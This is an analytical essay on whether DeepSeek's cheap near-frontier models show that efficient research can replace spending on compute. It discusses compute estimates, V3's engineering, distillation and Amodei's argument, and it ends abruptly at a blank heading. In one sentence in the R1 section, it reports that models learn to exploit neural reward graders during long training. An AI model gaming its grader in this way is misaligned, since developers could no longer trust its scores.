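# What low-cost near-frontier AI models show about spending, research efficiency and distillation

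## Training compute, compute efficiency and what a natural experiment can show

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI lab owned by High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade. It released DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 starts from the same base model as V3 and has further training in step-by-step reasoning. Both scored close to the best American models of the time, and DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) that within a week of R1's release, DeepSeek's app was the most-downloaded free app on Apple's US store and the chip designer Nvidia had lost more than $600 billion of its market value in one day.

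DeepSeek's hardware was part of the surprise. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of chips above certain thresholds for processing power and for the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia responded with the H800, a degraded version of its H100 that complied with the rules, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a training run on 2,048 of them. DeepSeek had used these chips, at a reported cost of a few million dollars, to train a model close to the frontier, the most capable models of the day. Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, three other Chinese labs with far less computing power than the leaders, have since released near-frontier models too. These cases raise the question of how much capability a given amount of computing power produces, and how far that depends on who is using it.

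### Models and their scores

A language model is a mathematical function whose parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. V3 has 671 billion of them. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training it learns to predict the next token in a body of text, which for V3 contained 14.8 trillion tokens. Post-training follows and uses far less data. It can include supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and a reward signal reinforces the better ones. R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, with rewards only for correct final answers and proper formatting. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that this training raised its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for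 high school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to produce a score. The following figures are percentages from the same paper. GPT-4o and o1 are OpenAI's models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is Anthropic's.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge, multiple choice | 87.2 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 91.8 | 90.8 |
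| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software repairs | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |

Newer models have long since passed these scores. R1 matched o1 unevenly. It was level in mathematics, a few points behind in science and far behind on obscure facts. DeepSeek ran the tests itself for every model except o1, whose scores it took from OpenAI's reports because access from mainland China was difficult.

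### Counting compute

Training compute, written C, is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. For most language models a short formula gives a good approximation:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, explains the 6. For each token, the forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, or 4, bringing the total to about 6. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that the formula implies a trade-off, because the same compute can be used for a larger model or for more training text.

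V3 is a mixture of experts, a design that splits the model into many sub-networks and runs only a few of them on each token. N should therefore count only V3's 37 billion active parameters, which gives a pre-training compute of 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give a figure 18 times too high.

Most leading American labs publish neither N nor D, so Epoch AI estimates training compute from the number of chips, their rated speed, the length of the run and an assumed utilisation, typically 30–50% of the rated speed. Where those details are missing, it uses secondhand reports or benchmark scores. Its margins of error range from a factor of 3 either way for well-documented models to a factor of 31 for the most speculative entries. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1 at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and o1 at 4 × 10²⁵, but calls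 the o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate". The tenfold gap between them is smaller than the 31-fold margin for the most speculative entries.

### Compute efficiency and effective compute

Language models improve fairly predictably with more training compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) fitted their prediction error to power laws in parameters, data and compute. The exponent for data was 0.095, so doubling the training text lowers the error by about 6% if model size is not the bottleneck. The percentage reduction is the same from one billion to two billion tokens as from one trillion to two trillion. This is why people in the field usually compare labs by multiples of compute rather than absolute amounts.

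Better algorithms and better data let developers reach a given capability with less training compute. Compute efficiency is how much capability a model gets from a given amount of training compute, compared with another model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls an improvement in it a "compute multiplier". His *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) gives the example of a multiplier of 2, with which a $5 million training run reaches a coding score that used to take a $10 million run. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this efficiency gain, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with a twofold gain has the same effective compute as a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the older methods. Algorithmic progress is the improvement in compute efficiency over time, measured as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed capability. The name is slightly misleading, since much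 of the fall may come from better data.

The definition assumes that an improvement multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every scale, but some improvements don't. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer's efficiency advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A lab with small training runs may therefore gain less from the same idea than a lab with large ones, so a single efficiency figure for a lab is a simplification.

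### Treating a compute limit as an experiment

Ideally a researcher would take many similar labs, cut the compute of half of them at random and compare their models some years later. Nobody can run that trial. Public health researchers have the same problem with large policies, so they look for natural experiments. *Natural Experiments*, a review of the method, defines these as any events outside a researcher's control that divide a population into exposed and unexposed groups. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*, a framework from 2025, also includes groups with different degrees of exposure. The classic example is John Snow's work on cholera in nineteenth-century London, which compared households supplied by different water companies, one of which drew from a cleaner stretch of the Thames.

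For AI labs, the treatment is a limit on compute and the outcome is capability. The comparison group is labs that built models at about the same time without the limit, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The limit affects labs to different degrees. DeepSeek's leaders acknowledged a fourfold disadvantage in compute, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek what the headlines miss*, while Epoch AI finds that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. The limit also persists. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

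Most of Snow's households had not picked their water company with cholera in mind. *Natural experiments for the evaluation of place-based public health interventions* gives Dunning's stricter definition, under which a study counts as a natural experiment only if exposure is as good as random. AI labs' exposure to the export controls does not meet that definition, because how hard the controls hit a lab depended partly on its earlier money and foresight, which probably also help it to build good models. By mid-2022, before the controls, High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the most advanced on the market, and only four other companies in China had as many.

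It is also unclear how severe DeepSeek's chip shortage was. CSIS cites reporting that the H800 was so close to the H100 that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling until legal sales of the H800 ended in October 2023. Amodei doubts that DeepSeek was substantially more constrained than American companies, and points to unconfirmed reports that it had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, perhaps a half to a third of what a major US lab had. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter controls. Still, if those reports are right, V3 is mainly evidence about the effects of a mild shortage, and we can infer little from it about a severe one.

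### What spoils the comparison

Labs differ in much more than compute. High-Flyer came out of high-frequency trading, where firms work obsessively to speed up their data centres, and a lab with that background might have been efficient on any budget. Efficiency also varies widely between labs that have plenty of chips. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and, by Epoch AI's account, performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that gap were a month's progress, efficiency would be improving by a factor of about 240 million a year, which is absurd. Two models can therefore differ fivefold in apparent efficiency with no export controls involved.

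A lab that comes second also benefits from knowing what the first has shown to be possible. A well-documented example from outside language models is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Within seven months of its debut, a small academic team with only a high-level description of it had built a system that scored 80.3% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 had scored 90.2%. Epoch AI estimates that the team used about half as much compute, but that figure leaves out the work of showing that such accuracy was possible. Several labs likewise produced reasoning models within months of o1. This kind of spillover complicates a natural experiment that compares groups of labs, because each group can benefit from the other's work.

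Besides borrowing ideas, a follower can train its model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). People loosely call this distillation, though in the strict sense the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The usual count of training compute includes the student but not the teacher. A developer can also train on another model's outputs without planning to. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* that it pre-trained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models.

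Published costs are also incomplete. DeepSeek states in its report that its $5.576 million figure covers the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. Developers generally spend heavily on such work, and Epoch AI finds that even MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final runs. A fair comparison would be between single training runs or between whole research programmes, but much of the early commentary on DeepSeek compared its single run with the entire budgets of American companies.

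The famous cases are also subject to selection bias, because a lab that spends six million dollars on a mediocre model gets no headlines. They therefore overstate what six million dollars usually buys. Correcting for this would require a sample that includes the failures.

Finally, developers can tune a model to the tests, knowingly or not, because most benchmark questions are public and leak into training data. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question or its solution, about six million texts in mathematics alone. It concedes that this filter would miss paraphrased questions and that scores on benchmarks from before 2024 may be inflated. Benchmarks with private questions are a better guide where they exist.

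### An invented example

Suppose that lab A released a model a year ago after a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and that lab B now matches its scores with 10²⁴. Lab B looks ten times as efficient. But suppose also that the field's compute efficiency improves threefold a year. An average lab would by now need only about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match the old model, so ordinary progress covers a factor of 3, and 10 ÷ 3 leaves about 3.3. In general,

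unexplained factor = (C of the older model ÷ C of the newer model) ÷ gᵗ

where g is the field's yearly improvement and t the gap in years.

The factor of 3.3 is the product of lab skill, distillation and measurement error, and an outsider can observe only that product. If training on a teacher's outputs halved the compute lab B needed, and tuning to the tests inflated its apparent efficiency by another factor of 1.3, then skill accounts for a factor of only about 1.3. If lab B had no teacher and its scores are accurate, skill accounts for the full 3.3.

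The unexplained factor is also very sensitive to g, and published estimates of g vary widely. If g is twofold a year, the unexplained factor is 5. If g is tenfold, the factor is 1, meaning the trend accounts for all of lab B's saving. The factor also depends on the time between the two models. With a gap of six months and threefold yearly progress, it is 5.8. The field's measured progress already includes some gains from distillation, so subtracting both the trend and distillation can count the same saving twice.

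Three competing interpretations of the low-cost models could account for the unexplained factor. The first is that scarcity pushed Chinese engineers to do better research, which can replace spending. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) made this argument nine days after R1's release. The second, consistent with RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), is that efficiency gains are a normal part of AI development and leading labs benefit from them too, so spending still determines who sets the frontier. The third is that the low-cost models get much of their capability from stronger, more expensive models that others paid to develop.

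## The case that better research replaced spending

The strongest form of this argument is that a shortage changes what engineers work on. A lab with money and access to chips can buy more of them when training gets slow, which is usually quicker and safer than rewriting its software. Without that access, a lab has to look for savings that its richer rivals have not needed. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) cites his remark in its study of how far better algorithms can make up for scarce hardware.

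Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, on up to 16,384 H100 chips, eight times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. Llama is a dense model, meaning it uses every parameter on every token. According to Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company chose this design over a mixture of experts because it makes training more stable. DeepSeek used the more complicated mixture-of-experts design. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, its engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe fitting each design decision to the limits of their hardware.

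For a small training run to support the argument, its savings must have come from research, and the shortage must have prompted that research. V3's techniques vary in how well they meet each condition.

### Mixture of experts

V3 has 61 layers. Each has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In all but the first three layers, DeepSeek split the feed-forward part into 257 small networks called experts. One expert processes every token. A router scores how well each of the other 256 suits the token and picks the top eight. Epoch AI calculates that the selectable experts across all layers hold about 653 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters. Each token uses one thirty-second of those, or about 20 billion, plus the parameters that all tokens share, for a total of 37 billion.

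V3 needs less arithmetic because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training takes about 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, including attention. The chips still need enough memory to store all 671 billion of V3's parameters.

Routers tend to send too many tokens to the same few experts. The others then learn little, and the chips holding the busy experts delay the rest. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, which makes the model slightly worse at its main task. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias that affects only which experts are chosen. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underloaded ones. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a test on a 229-billion-parameter model in which this change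 raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70.7% to 74.5%, while accuracy on MMLU fell from 68.3% to 67.2%. In smaller models, a penalty computed over a whole batch of text worked just as well as the bias, so the benefit seems to come from balancing the experts more loosely.

### Communication on restricted chips

A mixture-of-experts model creates a lot of traffic between chips. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips, so almost every token had to move between chips at almost every layer. Epoch AI estimates that sending tokens to their experts in the forward pass alone would have moved about 10²⁰ bytes, which would have taken 11 days over the network between DeepSeek's servers. Returning the results and doing the same in the backward pass could have pushed the total above 55 days, the length of the pre-training run.

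The export controls made this problem worse. By Epoch AI's figures, the links between chips inside a server run at about 100 gigabytes per second on the H800, compared with 225 on the H100. The H800's links are still about three times as fast as the network between servers, so DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers. The token crosses the slower network once per server, and the internal links then carry it to the right chips. DeepSeek also set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processors to move data, and wrote some of the code in PTX, a low-level instruction language for Nvidia chips.

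Even with these measures, communication took about as long as computation. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, runs most of the communication during computation. It pairs the forward pass of one batch of text with the backward pass of another, so that the chips can compute on one while they transfer data for the other. The run would have taken roughly twice as long if the chips had alternated between computation and communication.

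This work is the best evidence that scarcity prompted research, because a lab with faster links would have had less reason to do it. Some of it may have little value elsewhere. DeepSeek removed the four-server limit in its 2026 model, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which suggests the limit was a workaround for V3's hardware rather than an improvement in itself.

### 8-bit training

Labs usually train language models with numbers stored in 16 bits. V3 does most of its multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed and saves memory. But an 8-bit format covers a narrow range. To fit one unusually large value into that range, the software has to scale down all the numbers that share its scaling factor, and small ones get lost in rounding. DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers, such as a run of 128 intermediate results, its own scaling factor, so an outlier affects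 only its own group.

The H800 also keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one of DeepSeek's tests. V3's software therefore moves the running total to a 32-bit register at short intervals and keeps sensitive parts, such as attention and the router, in higher precision. DeepSeek compared 8-bit with 16-bit training on two smaller models, over about a trillion tokens, and found that the prediction error differed by less than 0.25%.

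### Multi-token prediction

V3 has a small extra module that predicts the token after the next one. It is meant to help the model learn more from each token, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed to train on one. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, adding the module to a model with 229 billion parameters raised its score from 44.5% to 53.7% on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and from 72.3% to 74.0% on GSM8K. Its MMLU score fell by about a point.

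The model's error in predicting ordinary text hardly changed. Researchers usually measure compute efficiency by prediction error, so the gain is hard to express as a multiple of compute. The module can also speed up output when the model is running, by drafting a token ahead for the main model to check.

### Latent attention, a saving in running the model

A model generates each token using a key and a value for every earlier token. The key helps to determine how relevant that token is, and the value carries its information. The model stores these in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them, but the cache grows with the length of the text and fills the chip's memory. V3 has 128 attention heads, which are parallel copies of this mechanism, and each head's keys and values have 128 numbers each. An ordinary design would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer.

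Multi-head latent attention instead stores a compressed vector of 512 numbers, plus 64 for the token's position. During training, the model learns how to compress keys and values and how to recover them. The cache holds 576 numbers in each of 61 layers, which takes about 70 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number. Zhao and colleagues put Llama 3.1 405B at 516 kilobytes per token, even though it already uses a simpler method to shrink its cache. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the two caches would take 9 and 66 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

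This saving comes mostly when running the model, so it explains little of V3's low training cost. The compression also adds arithmetic when V3 generates text. Epoch AI cites experiments by DeepSeek in which latent attention also gave better model quality than other memory-saving designs, but is unsure how far to trust them. Efficient generation did matter for training R1, which learned from many long answers it had generated itself.

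### Reinforcement learning in R1

The standard method of reinforcement learning for language models, PPO, trains a second network called a critic to predict how much reward an answer will earn. The critic is typically as large as the model itself. DeepSeek's alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, does without it. For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers, and the software compared each answer's reward with the others in its group:

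Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and Aᵢ is its advantage, which determines how strongly training makes similar answers more or less likely. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from them. This is one reason the method works much better on a base model that is already good, as V3 was.

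DeepSeek also saved compute on grading. For mathematics problems, a program compared the final answer with the known solution, and for coding problems, it ran tests. The company avoided neural reward models (networks trained to grade answers) for reasoning tasks. It had found that models learn to exploit these graders in long training runs, and the paper *DeepSeek-R1* adds that retraining the graders takes substantial compute.

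In January 2025, Epoch AI estimated that training R1-Zero took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a fifth of the compute used to pre-train V3. It guessed that the model generated about 65,000 answers per training step. DeepSeek has since reported 512 answers per step over 10,400 steps, which is about a hundredth of the total Epoch AI assumed. The answers may have been longer than Epoch AI assumed, but training probably still took much less compute than it estimated.

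### V3 against Llama 3.1 405B

The usual evidence for DeepSeek's efficiency is that V3 took far fewer GPU-hours to train than Llama 3.1 405B (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, including 2.664 million for pre-training, while Sanderson and colleagues give 30.84 million for Llama.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama ÷ V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
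| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Pre-training compute (6 × N × D) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 11.5 |
| GPU-hours | 2.788 million | 30.84 million | 11.1 |
| FLOP per GPU-hour | 1.18 × 10¹⁸ | 1.23 × 10¹⁸ | 1.04 |

The two labs got almost the same amount of arithmetic out of each GPU-hour. If we count only V3's pre-training hours, its figure rises to 1.23 × 10¹⁸ operations per GPU-hour and the difference disappears. So the elevenfold saving is almost exactly the ratio of active parameters, 405 billion to 37 billion, with no contribution from faster use of the hardware.

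DeepSeek's engineering on 8-bit numbers and communication did not make each chip do much more, because a mixture of experts uses chips inefficiently. Epoch AI estimates that V3 reached only about 23% of its chips' rated 8-bit speed, whereas Meta reports reaching 38–43% of the rated 16-bit speed, which is half the 8-bit one. In effect, the gain from 8-bit arithmetic made up for the losses from sending tokens between chips. Without DualPipe's overlap of communication and computation, the saving in GPU-hours might have been only five- or sixfold. The systems work was still a considerable achievement, because it let DeepSeek realize the saving that a mixture of experts offers in theory.

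### Was a dense model a fair comparison?

Meta was not trying to minimise compute, and Llama is five months older than V3. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that algorithmic progress is about threefold a year. At that rate, five months account for a factor of 1.6 in the 11.5-fold gap, leaving a factor of about 7.3 unexplained.

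Mixture of experts, which DeepSeek did not invent, could account for all of that. Modern versions date from 2017, and Google, which had plenty of chips, did much of the early work. Google's Switch Transformer trained about seven times as fast as a dense model with the same arithmetic per token. An earlier DeepSeek mixture of experts matched Meta's Llama 2 7B with 40% of the compute, a smaller gain of 2.5 times. The benefit depends on the models compared, and the threefold yearly trend may already include some of it. Still, a large part of V3's advantage over Llama came from a published design that Meta knew about and had decided not to use.

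V3 and Llama are not equally capable either. These are scores for the two base models, before post-training, from DeepSeek's own tests:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 61.6 | 49.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 65.2 | 54.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder general knowledge) | 64.4 | 52.8 |
| NaturalQuestions (factual recall) | 40.0 | 41.5 |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 51.3 | 56.8 |
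| Pile (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.548 | 0.542 |

V3 is well ahead in mathematics and programming, and DeepSeek had raised the share of both in its training text. The two models are nearly equal at predicting ordinary text. Some of V3's lead therefore probably comes from DeepSeek's choice of data.

Data can have a large effect on such comparisons because extra compute raises benchmark scores slowly. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was trained with about a sixth of the compute used for the 405B model, but after post-training it scored only 7 points lower on MMLU-Pro and 6 points lower on MATH. At that rate, a lab that gains six points from better data appears to have cut its compute by more than four-fifths.

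Comparing V3 with smaller dense models suggests a more modest saving in compute. Llama 3 70B took about twice V3's compute and scored significantly lower. Epoch AI attributes the difference to algorithmic progress and thinks better data may also have contributed. The fairest comparison would be with a mixture-of-experts model from the same period, built by a lab with plenty of chips, but the leading American labs do not publish their designs. Epoch AI's best guess in January 2025 was that DeepSeek was about six months behind those labs in software efficiency. If that is right, V3 was far more efficient than Meta's dense model but somewhat less efficient than the best work at OpenAI or Anthropic.

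### Techniques that pay off only at scale

The argument that better research replaced spending also holds only if a lab with little compute can find good ideas. Sanderson and colleagues examined this by dividing innovations into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help large models but do little for small ones or even harm them. They measured each innovation by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the same as Amodei's compute multiplier.

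The study uses published results to estimate gains of 20 to 50 for the Transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture of experts, and classes both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent techniques gave much smaller gains, about 1.7 each for two widely used ones, layer normalisation (which rescales the numbers inside a network) and rotary embeddings (which encode word order). The estimate of 11 for mixture of experts is weak because it attributes the whole difference between V3 and Llama to that one technique.

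The team then trained small models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. These are the gains it measured:

| Technique | Class | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |

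A gain below 1 means the technique wasted compute. Both attention techniques improved with scale, as the theory predicts, but neither saved compute. The supposedly scale-independent techniques lost part of their benefit, which fits the theory less well. The gain for sparse attention in the larger model also looks wrong, because sparse attention ended with a lower prediction error than the baseline, which should give a gain above 1 by the study's own method. The experiments left out mixture of experts, the technique that matters most for V3, and a model of 110 million parameters is thousands of times smaller than V3.

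*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) concludes that the most important techniques in V3 were compute-dependent and that labs with more compute have an advantage in finding such techniques. Tom Davidson, who researches the pace of AI progress, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* offers some support for this. Meta used runs of up to 10²² FLOP, together with its older Llama 2 models, to predict the 405B model's score on a science test, and came close. But Meta was extrapolating a design it had already chosen, which is easier than judging whether a new design will overtake the current one. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading labs now run on dozens or hundreds of H100s, more than most outsiders can get.

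### What it cost to develop V3's techniques

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, studied the same question by listing 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or V3 and adding up the compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. Nine needed almost no compute, mostly because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so a short test is enough. Barnett found that researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. A limit of eight H100s gives a similar result. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in China.

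This looks like strong support for the view that research can replace spending. The figures for DeepSeek's own contributions are less encouraging:

| DeepSeek's contribution | Compute in the published experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction, DeepSeek's version | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| Multi-head latent attention | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeekMoE, its mixture-of-experts design | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Fill-in-the-middle training, validation | 0.9 × 10²³ |
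| Load balancing without a penalty | 0.03 × 10²³ |

Four of the five are far above the GPT-2 cap. Together they total 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 16% of V3's pre-training compute, and Barnett's method leaves out failed and unpublished experiments. DeepSeek could use this much compute because it was short of chips only compared with the largest American companies. A lab with eight H100s probably could not have invented the same things, though it could have invented many other useful ones.

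Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the amount required also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take around 10²⁴ FLOP, and Barnett accepts that caps at that level may slow progress. But the study covers only research by labs that had compute to spare. Barnett notes that researchers under a tight limit would probably run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for different ideas. This repeats the scarcity argument, which can't be tested with past papers.

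### What V4 adds

DeepSeek's V4 models, released in 2026, continue the company's work on efficiency. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, of which 13 billion are active. Both accept up to a million tokens at once. At that length, attention accounts for most of the computation, because standard attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones.

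V4 shortens the list it has to read. One type of layer merges the entries for neighbouring tokens and reads only the most relevant merged entries. A second type merges far more tokens into each entry and reads all the entries. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that V4-Flash has 21 layers of the first type, which select the top 512 entries, and 20 of the second, which read a cache compressed 128 to 1. At that ratio, each layer of the second type reads about 7,800 entries for a million tokens.

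For a text of that length, *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2, a later version of V3, needs. V4-Flash needs 10% of the arithmetic and 7% of the cache. These figures are for running the models, so they do not show that V4 was cheap to train. The savings also shrink as the text gets shorter, and on a short prompt V4-Pro could take more arithmetic than V3.2 because it has more active parameters.

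V4 keeps V3's mixture-of-experts design and multi-token prediction with few changes. Its new optimiser, Muon, adjusts the parameters after each training step, and DeepSeek credits it with faster and more stable learning. V4 also reworks the connections between layers, a change intended to keep training stable.

V4-Flash is the clearest sign of a saving in training compute. Its pre-training took 6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (32 × 10¹²), or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three-quarters of V3's. In DeepSeek's own tests, its base model beats V3.2's on most benchmarks. A saving of a quarter in more than a year is small compared with a threefold yearly trend, but it understates the progress because V4-Flash also scores higher, and a small model usually needs extra training to reach a given score. V4-Pro, the stronger model, took about three times as much compute as V3.

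### When rivals can read the paper

One objection is that DeepSeek publishes its methods, so any advantage from them is temporary. A competitor with ten times the chips can adopt the same techniques and keep its hardware advantage. If the techniques' benefits grow with compute, the competitor may even gain more from them than DeepSeek did.

Defenders of the research view can answer that copying takes time. DeepSeek published its mixture-of-experts design in January 2024 and latent attention in May, but Llama 3.1 405B, the dense model Meta released that July, used neither. Labs choose the design of a large training run months in advance, so a new technique may have to wait for the next model. A lab that keeps finding new techniques could therefore stay more efficient than its rivals, even if they soon copy each one. Whatever Meta did later also doesn't change the fact that V3 matched or beat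 Llama 3.1 405B on most tests with far less compute.

But that answer assumes that efficient techniques mostly spread from DeepSeek to its rivals. By Barnett's count, DeepSeek developed only 5 of the 17 innovations in V3, and the other 12 came from elsewhere, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. This count may overstate DeepSeek's share, because companies tend to cite their own work. V4's optimiser also came from outside researchers, and its new connections between layers refine another group's design. By September 2026, outsiders were in turn building on V4. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026), for example, adapts a method for generating text faster to V4's compressed attention. DeepSeek's low training compute therefore depended partly on research that better-funded companies had paid for and published.

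## The case that spending still sets the frontier

People who hold this view accept that DeepSeek's engineering was good. But they argue that every leading lab constantly finds similar savings and uses them to build better models, so a cheap model that matches last year's best is little evidence of who will build next year's. They think compute determines which lab leads, while efficiency affects how much it costs other labs to follow. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion from data on many models.

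The best-known version of this argument is Amodei's January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Amodei headed a rival company, so he had an interest in the answer, and he wrote the essay to argue that V3 and R1 did not weaken the case for tighter export controls.

### Amodei's calculation

Amodei starts from the scaling curve, which relates a lab's training spending to its model's performance. He supposes, for illustration, that a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. He says leading labs often find compute multipliers (efficiency gains equivalent to having more compute) of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and very occasionally 10. His team estimated in 2020 that algorithmic progress cut the cost of reaching a given capability by a factor of 1.68 a year, and he guessed that the factor was about 4 in 2025.

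He then compares V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he says cost "a few $10M's" and which Anthropic trained 9 to 12 months before the essay. If costs fall fourfold a year, a lab should have been able to train an equally good model by then for a third to a quarter of the price. Amodei puts V3 a factor of 2 behind Sonnet on the scaling curve, meaning that Anthropic could have reached V3's level with half of Sonnet's budget and no new ideas. Together, the two factors (4 × 2) imply that a model like V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet. He concludes that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

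V3's reported cost of $5.576 million is an eighth of Sonnet's only if Sonnet cost about $45 million. The eightfold figure also assumes a full year between the models, but elsewhere in the essay Amodei describes V3 as close to American models 7 to 10 months older. At fourfold yearly progress, seven months gives a factor of 4^(7/12), or 2.2, and ten months gives 3.2. Replacing the full year's factor of four with these lowers the Sonnet cost at which V3 is exactly on trend to $25 million or $35 million. If Sonnet cost more, V3 beat the trend. All three figures are compatible with "a few" tens of millions, and Amodei declines to give the exact cost.

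The factor of 2 for quality is a judgement too. On Amodei's illustrative curve, doubling spending adds about 6 points. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was 6 points behind Sonnet on PhD-level science and 9 points behind on software repairs, which fits his estimate reasonably well, but it was 23 points ahead in competition mathematics. Amodei says Sonnet was also far better at real-world coding and conversation, which benchmarks capture badly. If the two models were in fact equally good, the factor of 2 would not apply and V3 would look twice as impressive.

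### Changing the rate and the comparison

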